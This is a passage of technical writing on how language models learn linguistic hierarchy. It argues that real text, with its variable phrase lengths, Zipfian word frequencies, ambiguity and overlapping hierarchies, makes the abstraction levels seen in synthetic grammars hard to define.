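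Distance also doesn't determine how abstract a pattern is. The rule that a noun can follow an adjective involves two neighbouring words but applies to thousands of them, whereas a quotation can be long without involving any general rule. Jian and Manning, for example, followed verb classes in GPT-2 small using one type of context, a verb followed by a preposition and "the". The difference between the classes was greatest at about step 3,000 for verbs with "to" and step 1,000 for verbs with "with". Growing range doesn't obviously explain this gap, and there is no known tree to show whether the two distinctions belong to the same level.

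### What text lacks

Real text differs from the fixed-tree grammars in at least four ways, and each makes "level" harder to define or to detect.

The subject of an English sentence can be one word or twenty, so the levels in text don't end at fixed distances. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured how many bits four language models needed to encode books and scientific papers as they were given more of the preceding text. The number fell smoothly over twelve doublings of the context length, with no plateaus. Each curve is an average over 500 documents, which could hide steps that occur at different distances in different documents. Even so, a researcher can't identify levels from the average loss on text as they can on a dense grammar.

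Words and constructions also have very unequal frequencies. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) relates the scaling of language models to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. The 10,000th word is then about 10,000 times rarer than the most common one, and learning which words tend to be next to it should take about 10,000 times as much data. If the exponent for WikiText held that far, the same increase in data would extend the usable context more than a hundredfold. A model could therefore learn long-range patterns of common words well before short-range patterns of rare ones, and a method that averaged over both would give a misleading order of learning.

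Context-free rules describe most but not all of the syntax of natural languages, as Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge. Sorting strings into synonyms works only if strings with the same parent are interchangeable. In English, "the dog" and "the theorem" are both noun phrases, but they make different verbs likely. A real sentence can also have more than one tree. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either the speaker or the man may have the telescope, so a probe has no single correct set of hidden symbols to find.

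The most basic difference between text and a synthetic grammar is that text has several hierarchies at once. The word "dog" is part of a noun phrase, which is part of a clause, but it is also a kind of animal and may contribute to the topic of a paragraph. A feature that responds to "dog" is therefore low in one hierarchy and perhaps in the middle of another, while a rank correlation requires a single order. A researcher can still measure how common each feature is and how much context it depends on, and check whether these explain when the model learns it before attributing the timing to a level of abstraction.
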